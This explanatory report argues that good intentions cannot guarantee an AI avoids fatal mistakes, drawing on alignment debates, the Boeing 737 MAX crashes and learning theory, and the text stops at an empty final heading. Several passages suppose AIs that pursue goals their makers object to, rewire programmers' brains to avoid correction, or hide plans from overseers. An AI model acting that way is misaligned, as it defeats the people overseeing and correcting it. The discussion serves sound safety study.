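# Could a Well-Intentioned AI Still Make Fatal Mistakes, and How Reliable Would It Have to Be?

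## What does it mean for a well-intentioned AI to make a fatal mistake?

Some people think an AI that sincerely wanted to do good would never make a mistake that kills someone. This view is appealing because accidentally killing a person is close to the worst thing a benevolent agent could do, so such an agent would surely check its work, hold back when in doubt and avoid anything that might kill someone. If the view is right, the hard part of making AI safe is giving it good intentions. If it is wrong, anyone who wants to let an AI make life-and-death decisions must first work out what else to require of it.

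In this report, a high-stakes decision is one where a mistake could kill or seriously harm people, such as setting a drug dose or deciding whether to shut down a chemical plant. A fatal mistake is one that kills someone. It is the clearest kind of irreversible mistake, one that no later action can repair.

The argument usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. As of late 2026, AI agents, which act in steps toward a goal, can look up information, run software tools, plan sequences of actions and change things in the digital or physical world (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). The best agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

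The word "most" in the definition of AGI matters. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike those seen in people. A person who can explain a drug's chemistry can usually also read the label on the bottle. An AI's skill at one task is much weaker evidence of its skill at another, so a hospital that knows a system counts as an AGI still knows rather little about how it will handle a particular life-or-death decision.

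### Meaning well and getting it wrong

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gives a widely used definition of a well-intentioned AI. An AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. "Aligned" describes the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability, so learning more about the employer makes the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. Researchers now often call this property intent alignment.

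Christiano listed several ways an aligned AI can go wrong. It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what the operator wants at that moment. It may know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, or foresee it but not realise that the operator would mind. It may make moral or psychological errors. It may also try to build another aligned AI and accidentally build an unaligned one. This is probably the most worrying mistake, because the second system would have bad motives even though the first had good ones.

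In Christiano's example, an AI thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do whatever H wants and had a false belief about what that was. Philosophers would say that it was trying to do what H wants *de dicto* (whatever that turns out to be) and not *de re* (the specific thing H wants, which was to have oranges). The same kind of mistake can be fatal in medicine. An AI that wants a patient to recover might order penicillin because it believes the patient tolerates it, but a patient with a severe allergy could die within the hour.

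The AI could have asked H first. On Christiano's account, it should decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. But it may misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so fail to ask a question it should have asked. In an online exchange that led up to the essay, Christiano said that an AI trying to do what people want could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and that he thought any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

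Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected to this feature. In a review of the essay, she pointed out that an agent which "means well" counts as aligned even when false assumptions about the user or the world lead it to harm the user. A capable agent's well-meant mistake could be far worse than choosing the wrong fruit. It could be a sophisticated plan, competently carried out, that ends in catastrophe for the user. Kosoy considered intent alignment too weak to address the urgent part of the problem. She preferred to look for mathematical guarantees that limit how far an AI's results can fall short of the best achievable, judged by the user's beliefs.

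She also doubted that the definition draws a clear line. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches how people behave and infers what they want. The inference depends on assumptions about how behaviour reflects wishes. If those assumptions are poor enough, the AI may infer and pursue a goal that has nothing to do with what the person wants. One observer could say that this AI is trying to serve the user but is badly wrong about how, while another could say that it is pursuing an alien goal, and nothing in its behaviour obviously settles which of them is right.

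Christiano conceded in the essay that the definition was "extremely imprecise", and that it is unclear what "intention" or "motive" means for an AI. For instance, a system does not necessarily want what its developers trained it to achieve, just as few humans try to maximise the number of their descendants even though evolution selected them for reproductive fitness. He thought a broader definition would also be defensible, but he preferred the narrow one mainly because the broad one includes many problems that seemed to him less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He later withdrew his point about urgency, saying that a definition is a bad way to settle research priorities, but he still wanted a separate name for the problem of motive.

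The narrow definition seems reasonable for dividing up research, but it would give a patient very little assurance, and on that point Kosoy has the stronger argument. Both agree on the fact that matters most for the claim, which is that an agent can mean well, in the ordinary sense, and still do terrible harm. "Well-intentioned" will therefore mean here that an AI is trying to do what the people it serves want, or what is good for those it affects, whether or not it succeeds. The part about those it affects goes beyond Christiano's definition, since an operator may want something that is bad for everybody else.

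### Four ways an AI can cause a death

A mistake is a harmful choice that comes from false beliefs, poor reasoning or missing information, and not from a bad aim. For example, a hospital AI that sets drug doses might read a patient's weight as 150 kilograms when the nurse had entered pounds, and order more than twice the safe amount. If the patient dies, the death alone isn't enough to tell what went wrong.

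Suppose instead that the system reads everything correctly and chooses the best available drug, but the patient dies from a reaction that affects one person in a million and that no test can predict. The decision was sound and the outcome was bad luck. Whether a death was a mistake or bad luck depends on what information the system could have had, and this is easier to judge from a long record than from a single case. Over many cases, deaths from bad luck should occur about as often as the system predicted, while mistakes occur where it missed or underestimated the danger.

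A wrong aim is also different from a mistake, because better knowledge corrects a mistake but makes a system more effective at pursuing a wrong aim. If the hospital set the system to shorten patients' stays, it might withhold treatments that would keep them in bed longer. Some patients could die as a result, even though the system had made no error in pursuing its aim. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sees this danger in the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue.

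The remaining cause is misuse, as when a staff member who wants a patient dead orders a lethal dose and the system obeys. Here it matters whom a well-intentioned AI is trying to serve. A system that only tries to do what its operator wants may carry out the order without error, while one that also cares about the patient would have to refuse.

Christiano contrasted an AI that secretly plots to kill people with one that overlooks a moral problem. The first is not trying to do what people want, and it hides its plan because it knows they would object. The second is making a mistake, and it has nothing to hide because it does not know the problem is there. Concealment is therefore good evidence of a wrong aim, but its absence proves little, since the hospital system that shortens stays might do so openly.

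Real accidents do not always fit these categories neatly. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply against the oncoming air. On both flights a faulty sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots, who lacked proper training to deal with it, could not recover.

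MCAS was not an AI, and it is a stretch to say it was trying to do anything, but an AI in its place would raise the same puzzle. Whether the crashes count as mistakes depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and the widest boundary is best for anyone deciding whether to board the plane. The software alone had a harmless aim and a false "belief", which makes the crashes look like mistakes. If the system includes the sensor, the equipment was defective. If it also includes Boeing's engineers, the trouble began when they let a single sensor trigger the software. Sensors do fail, and a sound design would have allowed for that, so the failure was not just bad luck.

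### Reliability, robustness and safety

If good intentions are not enough, an AI must also be reliable. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses or length of time. Pan and colleagues apply this definition to AI and insist that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. Without these, "the system is 99.9% reliable" is meaningless. An average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not enough either, because it measures what a system is capable of, and a hospital needs to know how often the system will fail over thousands of ordinary working days.

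The answer depends largely on how failure is defined. Pan and colleagues would count some correct answers as failures, if the system reached them by unsound reasoning, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. They would count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person instead of answering. They also describe a failure in which every part seems to work. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair.

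If failure is poorly defined, a system can cause a disaster without being counted as failing. An infusion pump whose maker loaded the wrong dosing table might deliver exactly the dose in the table every hour and poison the patient. The pump would be perfectly reliable by the standard "delivers the programmed dose", but it would not be safe. Safety depends on whether the pump causes harm, regardless of its specification. An unreliable pump can also be safe, though one that never switches on is safe only if nobody needs the drug.

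Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was built and tested for. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. For example, a dosing system tested only on adults may be highly reliable for adults but fail for newborns. An AI meant for high-stakes decisions will meet situations that nobody tested, so a good record under familiar conditions is only limited evidence that it will be reliable. Pan and colleagues also note that evidence about one configuration may no longer hold once developers change the model, instructions or tools, which they do often.

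### Two readings of "allow"

The claim that a well-intentioned agent would never *allow* itself to make a fatal error can mean two quite different things.

A well-intentioned AI would, almost by definition, never knowingly accept a particular death, except in tragic choices where someone dies whatever it does. For example, it would not give a patient a dose it knew would kill them. It would also avoid any error it recognized in advance, but it could still make a fatal mistake because it would not foresee the death.

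On the other reading, the agent would never act while knowing that some of its decisions, over a long enough run, will turn out to be fatal errors. This would be a real safeguard, but no agent working on a large scale can meet it. Suppose an AI makes a fatal error once in every million decisions. It can rightly be 99.9999% confident that any single decision is safe. If *p* is the chance of a fatal error in each decision and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* decisions is $1-(1-p)^n$. Over ten million decisions, the AI should expect about ten fatal errors, and the chance that it makes none is roughly one in 22,000. It can therefore consistently be nearly certain that each decision is safe while expecting some of them to be fatal, just as a careful author who has checked every sentence of a long book still expects it to contain an error somewhere.

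An agent that refused to act on those terms would have to refuse altogether, and refusing also harms people. The patients would still need their drugs, and somebody else, who also makes errors, would have to set the doses. Any surgeon with a long career ahead can expect to make some serious errors, and nobody concludes from this that surgeons do not care about their patients. We can fairly expect the agent to know roughly how often it errs. That requires calibration, a match between its stated confidence and how often it is right.

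Much of the claim's appeal seems to come from confusing its two readings. The first is plainly true, which makes the second seem plausible, even though the second would rule out nearly all useful work. It is equally easy to make the opposite error and conclude that because an AI will make mistakes, its mistakes will be disastrous. A reader commenting on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025) points out that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and asks whether errors of that sort do much to reduce humanity's advantage over chimpanzees, which they do not. How often and how badly an AI errs has to be measured. A defender of the claim can also fall back on a stronger position, that the AI would notice the flaw in its own design and correct it. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore expected something close to this of an AGI programmed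 to be friendly.

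## Would good intentions stop an AI from making fatal mistakes?

The stronger position credits the AI with more than kindness. It holds that a well-intentioned AI would know it can be wrong and would do something about it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI wants not to kill anyone.
2. It knows that it can be wrong.
3. An agent with that wish and that knowledge takes whatever precautions are needed.
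4. Such precautions exist, and the AI can find them.
5. So the AI makes no fatal mistake.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. A well-intentioned AI has the wish by definition, though it also wants other things, such as getting patients treated. We can easily grant that it has the knowledge too. The argument therefore depends mostly on the two claims about precautions, which people tend to leave unstated.

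### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

The closest published version of the argument is a 2014 paper by Loosemore, in which he criticizes stories about friendly AIs that do monstrous things. In one, taken from the psychologist Gary Marcus, developers program an all-powerful computer to maximize human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had published a variant in which the machine rewires people's brains to be happiest when they sit quietly in jars.

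Loosemore was building on an older dispute. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed a superintelligent machine that would learn to make people happy, judging their happiness from their faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI asked whether a network trained to recognize smiling faces would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley. If so, a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, he also complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation of his idea, since anyone able to build a superintelligence could also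 build better-than-human recognition.

Hibbard was surely right that such a machine could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, but Yudkowsky worried about which of them its goal would count. If a network learns from a million labelled photographs and none shows a molecular smiley, the photographs don't determine whether the category it learns includes one. Yudkowsky added that even if the developers excluded every smiley and doll, the machine would still try to turn all available matter into smiling human faces, which nobody intended.

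Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. He claimed that all these stories depend on what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once an AI that follows this doctrine reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, however much evidence people show it. The story about the drip only works if the programmers tell the AI that the drip is obviously the result of a design error and the AI answers that it doesn't care.

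Loosemore argued that an intelligent system could not follow that doctrine because it would know at least five things about itself. Many of its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, so it could never be sure it had found a true instance of, say, "infelicity". New information can overturn its current beliefs. The probabilities it uses contain unavoidable errors. Changes to its reasoning software may alter its conclusions unexpectedly. And because its computing resources are limited, it has to cut its searches short, so an answer may depend on exactly where it stopped.

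Loosemore concluded that an AI built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction between its knowledge of itself and its behavior. It would then redesign itself to weigh many weak constraints together, so that no single badly written goal could take over. It would also give a secure place to "checking code", which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. The 2014 abstract says the AI would make itself safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, more carefully predicts that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer". Loosemore added that an AI that could ignore something as obvious as the objections to the drip had presumably been ignoring obvious things all along, and so would never have learned enough to be dangerous.

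Loosemore's five facts are good evidence for the premise that the AI knows it can be wrong, but they don't support the conclusion that it makes no fatal mistake. He himself calls episodes of fallibility "virtually inevitable", and the redesigned AI would still have loose concepts, imperfect probabilities and limited time. If he is right, it would still make errors but would no longer defend them against all evidence.

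### Knowing what people meant

In the online exchange *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter replied to Loosemore that the doctrine was indeed crazy but that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never held it. Their view is summed up in the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. On this view, the AI understands the protests and updates its beliefs, so it knows that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It goes ahead with the drip anyway because they built it to make people happy, not to do what they want.

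The reply also rules out relying on a clever enough AI to repair its own goal. Such an AI could probably work out which goal its makers ought to have given it, but that would give it no reason to adopt the goal unless it already cared about what they meant. It would have to judge any redesign by standards that came from the version people wrote, and they had to write that version before any superintelligence existed to advise them.

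Another participant in the exchange suggested "value infallibility" as a better name for what Loosemore had noticed. An AI can accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still never question its goal, because evidence can't show a goal to be false. Suppose developers tell an AI to make human brain chemistry resemble a stored sample. It may take advice on how to do this, but arguments about true happiness or human rights are irrelevant to that goal. Suppose instead that they tell it to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. This AI would change course if someone persuaded it that it had misunderstood the programmers, but no argument would get it to start listening to everybody else.

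Loosemore answered that he had meant this all along. The doctrine was his shorthand for an AI that knows its programming is lousy and the result will be catastrophic, but goes ahead because its developers hardwired it to. He accepted that some planning mechanisms would produce such behavior, but thought machines built on them would be too erratic to ever outsmart humanity. A critic in the same exchange objected that doing something stupid because you think it is correct is different from seeing that it is stupid and being compelled to do it, but Loosemore saw no substantial difference.

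The critic has the stronger argument. An agent can understand what its makers wanted and want something else without contradicting itself, unlike an agent that believes both that it may be wrong and that it cannot be wrong.

This persuasive reply doesn't apply to a well-intentioned AI. The AI in the dopamine story has a bad aim because it pursues a chemical state, not what people want or what is good for them. A well-intentioned AI cares about those things by definition. If it is unsure what people want, it is uncertain about a fact, and a crowd shouting that they don't want a drip is very clear evidence. Loosemore's expectation therefore seems reasonable here. An AI that aims to serve people and is intelligent enough to understand a protest should stop.

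Yudkowsky thought checking code was an extremely good idea but worried that an AI told to satisfy its programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains than to change its plan. Loosemore reasonably asked why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would not consult them before rewiring their brains. Consultation would prevent the drip because anybody can see what is wrong with it, but most fatal mistakes look reasonable at the time. If an AI orders penicillin for a patient whose allergy appears nowhere in the records, the doctor it consults will probably approve the order.

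### Knowing that one will be wrong somewhere

A different reply does apply to the well-intentioned AI. The AI avoids the fatal mistakes it foresees, so the argument works only if the AI foresees them all or can guard against those it doesn't foresee.

The knowledge in Loosemore's list is general, but guarding against a particular mistake requires specific knowledge. It is useful for a driver to know that people sometimes misjudge the speed of oncoming cars, but the driver still doesn't know which car's speed they are about to misjudge.

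A defender of the argument can point out that some precautions prevent even mistakes that nobody foresaw. The driver can slow down everywhere, and an AI can think for longer, ask for a second opinion, or wait. A well-intentioned AI would often take these precautions. But it would have to decide when to stop thinking, whether a case is worth a second opinion, and whether waiting is safe, using the same fallible reasoning.

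A well-intentioned AI may still miss an error if the tool it uses to check its work is flawed. Suppose developers give a dosing AI a built-in calculator with a rare bug that sometimes misplaces the decimal point. The AI wants the patient to live, so it repeats the calculation, gets the same wrong answer, and becomes more confident in it. A more conscientious AI would check ten times and become more confident still. To catch the error, it would have to use a different calculator, and it would need a reason to suspect this part of itself rather than one of the thousands of others it relies on. It could check every part by independent means, but some patients cannot wait that long.

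So it is doubtful that the AI can find the precautions it needs even where they exist, and learning theorists have proved results about whether they always exist. A separate problem with the claim that it would take *whatever* precautions are needed is that somebody has to judge what is needed, as Boeing's engineers did for the 737 MAX.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes killed 346 people, and the official investigations do not support the account in which this was bad luck and nobody did much wrong. In that account, the MCAS software did exactly what its designers wanted, but an unlikely sensor failure fed it false information.

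The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash, Boeing added MCAS partly to meet a certification rule about how the controls feel as a plane approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no new simulator training. Both goals were reasonable, and the second would also save airlines money.

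The first aircraft to crash had malfunctioned on an earlier flight. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted it with a refurbished sensor, which gave false readings on the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts that a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognized the problem. The crew cut the electrical power to the stabilizer, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled, and landed safely. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention cutting the power, which had saved the plane.

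The next morning a different crew took the same plane out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

KNKT traced the first accident back through Boeing's safety analysis. The engineers had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rules required detailed failure analysis only for those two classes, so Boeing did not do it for this hazard. That analysis could have shown that the design depended on a single sensor.

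Boeing's simulator tests had gaps too. They covered unwanted stabilizer movements of up to 0.6 degrees, the original limit, but not the 2.5 degrees that the finished system could produce at low speed. Boeing never simulated a false sensor reading, which in the accidents also set off a confusing set of alarms.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility that MCAS might activate repeatedly. They judged this no worse than a single activation because they assumed the pilots would cancel each one. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, they also assumed a crew would respond within three seconds. The crew that survived took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, and the crew that died never identified it. Near the end of the fatal flight, the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that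 the certification rules allow even for a short time.

A bad sensor reading was also a realistic possibility. KNKT counted 25 occasions in 17 years when 737s had given a false or unexpected stall warning around takeoff, and concluded that Boeing "should have foreseen and assessed" failures of this sensor. The plane already had a second such sensor on the other side of the fuselage.

Other people also made mistakes, and Boeing's errors alone would not have caused the Lion Air disaster. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. Investigators still disagree about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, thinks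 a bird probably struck the sensor, and points out that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. It also held that the crew could have recovered the plane by following procedures that existed by then, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

If the NTSB is right about the crew, the second crash is even stronger evidence against the argument. By then everyone involved knew about a mistake that had killed 189 people, and had strong reason to prevent another. Boeing had sent out instructions, but the same failure killed 157 more people less than five months after the first crash.

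The case does show that a system can run its code as written and still kill people. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so it did not fully do what its designers wanted. MCAS also had no intentions, so the case cannot show what difference good ones would have made.

Suppose a well-intentioned AI had been in MCAS's place, with the same false reading. It would probably have pushed the nose down the first time. It would then have detected the pilots pulling back and cancelling the command, and again after the next push. MCAS registered the pilots' electrical corrections but used them only to reset itself, and five seconds later it could push again. An AI that cared whether the pilots lived, and knew that sensors fail, would have taken their resistance as strong evidence that something was wrong. It would very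 likely have stopped well before the twentieth attempt.

So good intentions might well have saved both planes, but only because the error came as a series of small pushes and the two pilots objected to each one. If the first push had been enough to bring the plane down, a system that cared about the pilots would have learned of its mistake too late to help them.

The engineers are a better test of the argument than the software. They presumably did not want to kill anyone, they knew that sensors fail, and they even discussed the sequence of events that later killed 346 people. They could have used the second sensor as a precaution, but they thought they didn't need it.

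The Boeing case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Boeing was arguably not a purely well-intentioned agent. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors that the House committee's investigation blamed. An AI with no sales targets might plausibly have looked harder for problems. But the mistake about reaction times didn't require greed. The engineers relied on an official figure for how quickly pilots respond, and it was wrong by minutes.

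### An AI that dispatches ambulances

Even an agent that judged every risk correctly would skip some precautions. For example, an AI that takes emergency calls and dispatches ambulances for a large city might save 50 people a year who would have died under the old system. It might also kill 2 people a year who would have lived, perhaps by sending a crew to the wrong street or mistaking a heart attack for indigestion. Switching it off would prevent those 2 deaths, but the 50 people it would have saved would die.

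Suppose the AI handles 100,000 calls a year and makes a fatal error in two of them, or one in every 50,000. It knows this rate, but those two calls look like all the others when they come in.

The AI can be certain of never killing anyone by sending an ambulance to the wrong place if it refuses to dispatch any, but it would then let 50 people die to spare 2. Even if it counted a death it causes as 24 times as bad as one it fails to prevent, it would still prefer to keep working, because 2 × 24 is 48, which is less than 50. Whether the two deaths are morally acceptable is a separate question, but an AI that cares about everyone who might call has a strong reason not to switch itself off.

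It could instead be more careful. Suppose that confirming every address would prevent one of the two deaths but delay every ambulance by 20 seconds, and that 3 of the 50 lives would be lost to the delay. The AI would do better to leave this precaution out. But suppose it notices that the preventable death always comes from the 1% of calls in which the caller's description of the place doesn't match the phone's location. If it confirms the address only in those calls, it prevents the same death and loses about 1% as many lives to delay, or 0.03 a year.

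| What the AI does | Lives saved per year | Deaths caused by error | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms every address | 47 | 1 | 46 |
| Confirms only the doubtful addresses | 49.97 | 1 | 48.97 |

In general, if a precaution prevents *d* deaths by error and costs *c* lives through delay, the AI's net benefit changes from 50 − 2 to

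$$(50 - c) - (2 - d) = 48 + (d - c),$$

so the precaution is worth taking only if *d* is greater than *c*. Since there are only 2 deaths to prevent, even a perfect check is not worth having if it costs more than 2 lives a year.

The best option in the table still leaves one expected death from error each year. If fatal errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given year is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%. The AI would choose this option knowing the risk, and given what it knows, it would be right to. The argument for infallible good intentions depends on the assumption that an agent which hates killing would keep adding precautions until the risk was gone. In this example, the AI stops before that point because it wants to save people.

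The figures are invented, and the example generously assumes that the AI knows its own error rate and the downside of each precaution. A real system might believe that it kills 2 people a year when it kills 20, or fail to notice that the mismatched calls are the dangerous ones. It would then choose the wrong row of the table despite its good intentions. The result would also be different if precautions had no downside. An AI that only files reports overnight, with nobody waiting for them, can keep checking them until morning, so we should expect far fewer errors from it.

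### What good intentions can do

Good intentions still give an agent a reason to look for its errors and reduce them, even after its developers have stopped asking it to. The dispatcher would go back over old calls, find out which patients died, and compare the outcomes with its predictions, which is how it would discover the mismatched addresses. A system that didn't care might have the same records but never check them unless somebody told it to.

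If two AI systems have equal ability and information, but only one cares about the people it affects, that one should make fewer fatal mistakes because it will use some of its ability to find out where it goes wrong. We can't infer from this how many fewer it would make. A capable, closely supervised system that is indifferent to people might well kill fewer of them than a kind but incompetent one.

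Good intentions should also make errors easier for other people to find. The captain who left the switches out of his report probably meant no harm, but the next crew needed to know about them. An AI that cared about the next crew, and understood what they needed, would have included the switches. It would also report its own near misses, even when they made it look bad. Its estimate of its own error rate could also be wrong, so it should want outsiders to check that estimate rather than ask them to trust it because it means well.

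Most of this depends on having errors to learn from. The dispatcher can find the pattern in the mismatched calls because each mistake kills one person and leaves a record for the next call. An AI that controls the gates of a large dam may get no second case to compare with the first, so it would have to be careful enough before it made its first mistake.

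## Can caution rule out irreversible mistakes?

The argument that good intentions are infallible assumes that some precautions are good enough to work the first time, and that an AI can find them. Computer scientists have tested this assumption mathematically, and their results suggest that caution can make irreversible mistakes rare under fairly demanding conditions, but can't rule them out. The agents in these proofs pursue a numerical reward and have no intentions, good or bad. Most of the limits still apply to a well-intentioned AI, because they come from what an agent can know, and good intentions don't let an agent learn more from the same evidence.

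### Learning from mistakes that can be repaired

Most learning algorithms work by trial and error. A chess program tries a move, loses, and plays that move less often in future. Losing does no lasting damage because the next game starts with a fresh board. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory depends on assuming that the agent's actions have no permanent effect, that the agent can undo any effect, or that somebody resets it from time to time.

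In an ergodic world, an agent that follows a suitable policy (a rule for choosing actions) can reach any state from any other with probability 1, so it can always get back to where it was. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that nothing in such a world is really dangerous. They think assuming ergodicity is worse than most simplifications. An algorithm built for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm built for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in the real one because it doesn't account for catastrophic failure.

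The usual measure of success is also unsuitable. Theorists measure an agent's regret, the gap between its results and those of a reference policy, and are normally satisfied if the average regret per decision falls towards zero. Suppose each mistake kills one person, and an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. By this standard the agent is learning well, because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, even though it has killed 1,000 people.

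Averages can also mislead because, in some processes, the average over many runs differs from what a single agent experiences over time (*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, 2026). If gamblers repeatedly stake all their money on a coin toss that either triples it or loses it, their average wealth grows by half with every toss, but after ten tosses all but about one in a thousand are broke.

If nobody resets the agent, trial and error can be hopeless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which, so intelligence doesn't help.

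Developers could let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, where they do no harm. This is worth doing, but a general-purpose agent will eventually meet a situation that the simulator didn't include. Mistakes are also more serious for agents than for chatbots. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes, a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, while an agent's wrong action may already have changed something and may have removed some of the ways to undo the change.

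### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that things end badly for a certain kind of thorough learner. At each step their agent takes an action, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It gives less weight to later rewards. Nobody resets it, and it can't rule out in advance any world a computer could simulate.

The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. In any of these worlds, such an agent's expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best it could achieve from its current position. (A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that only have to meet this standard on average over time.) The standard is modest because it only considers what the agent can still achieve. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit still meets it if it does as well as anyone could there.

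The proof also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that had found such a way could reasonably stop exploring.

Suppose the agent tries a sequence of actions, such as opening all the gates of a dam at once, seven times and then never again. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which an eighth attempt brings maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent must do well in it, and to do so it has to make the eighth attempt. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions for as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.

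If each attempt at one of those sequences has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as *n* grows. At a risk of 1% per attempt, the agent has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts.

So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second condition incapacitated. A real-world agent that couldn't destroy itself even if it tried would have lost a great many abilities. They mention psychiatric hospitals, whose staff know that a patient can do serious harm with a pen.

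The theorem holds for any event, not just those that affect the agent's own survival. If the event is killing a patient, an asymptotically optimal hospital AI will eventually either kill one or lose every recognizable opportunity to do so.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it sets no deadline, so "sooner or later" could mean in a billion years, and because nobody has to build an agent like this. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A sensible AI would make the same choice. The theorem does show that an agent can't be guaranteed both to eventually act optimally in every possible world and to never make an irreversible mistake.

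A Bayesian agent gives up the guarantee of optimality. It assigns a probability to each possible world, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions, which we can picture as levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a 50% probability that this second lever never gives a reward, 25% that it gives 1 from the start, and 25% spread across later starting times. It values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's.

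On this scale, pulling the safe lever forever is worth 0.5. Trying the uncertain lever once at the start is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so the agent should experiment. But suppose it tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the lever will ever pay is now only 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46. The agent goes back to the safe lever for good, even though the other one might start paying at step 101.

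If a failed pull would destroy the agent, the first try would be worth only 0.25. The agent never thinks the lever has a better than even chance of working, so it would never pull it. This precaution requires no special safety rule, but it depends entirely on the agent's starting probabilities. An agent that was 60% sure the lever worked would pull it, and if it was wrong, it would be destroyed before it could learn from the mistake.

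### An agent that assumes the worst

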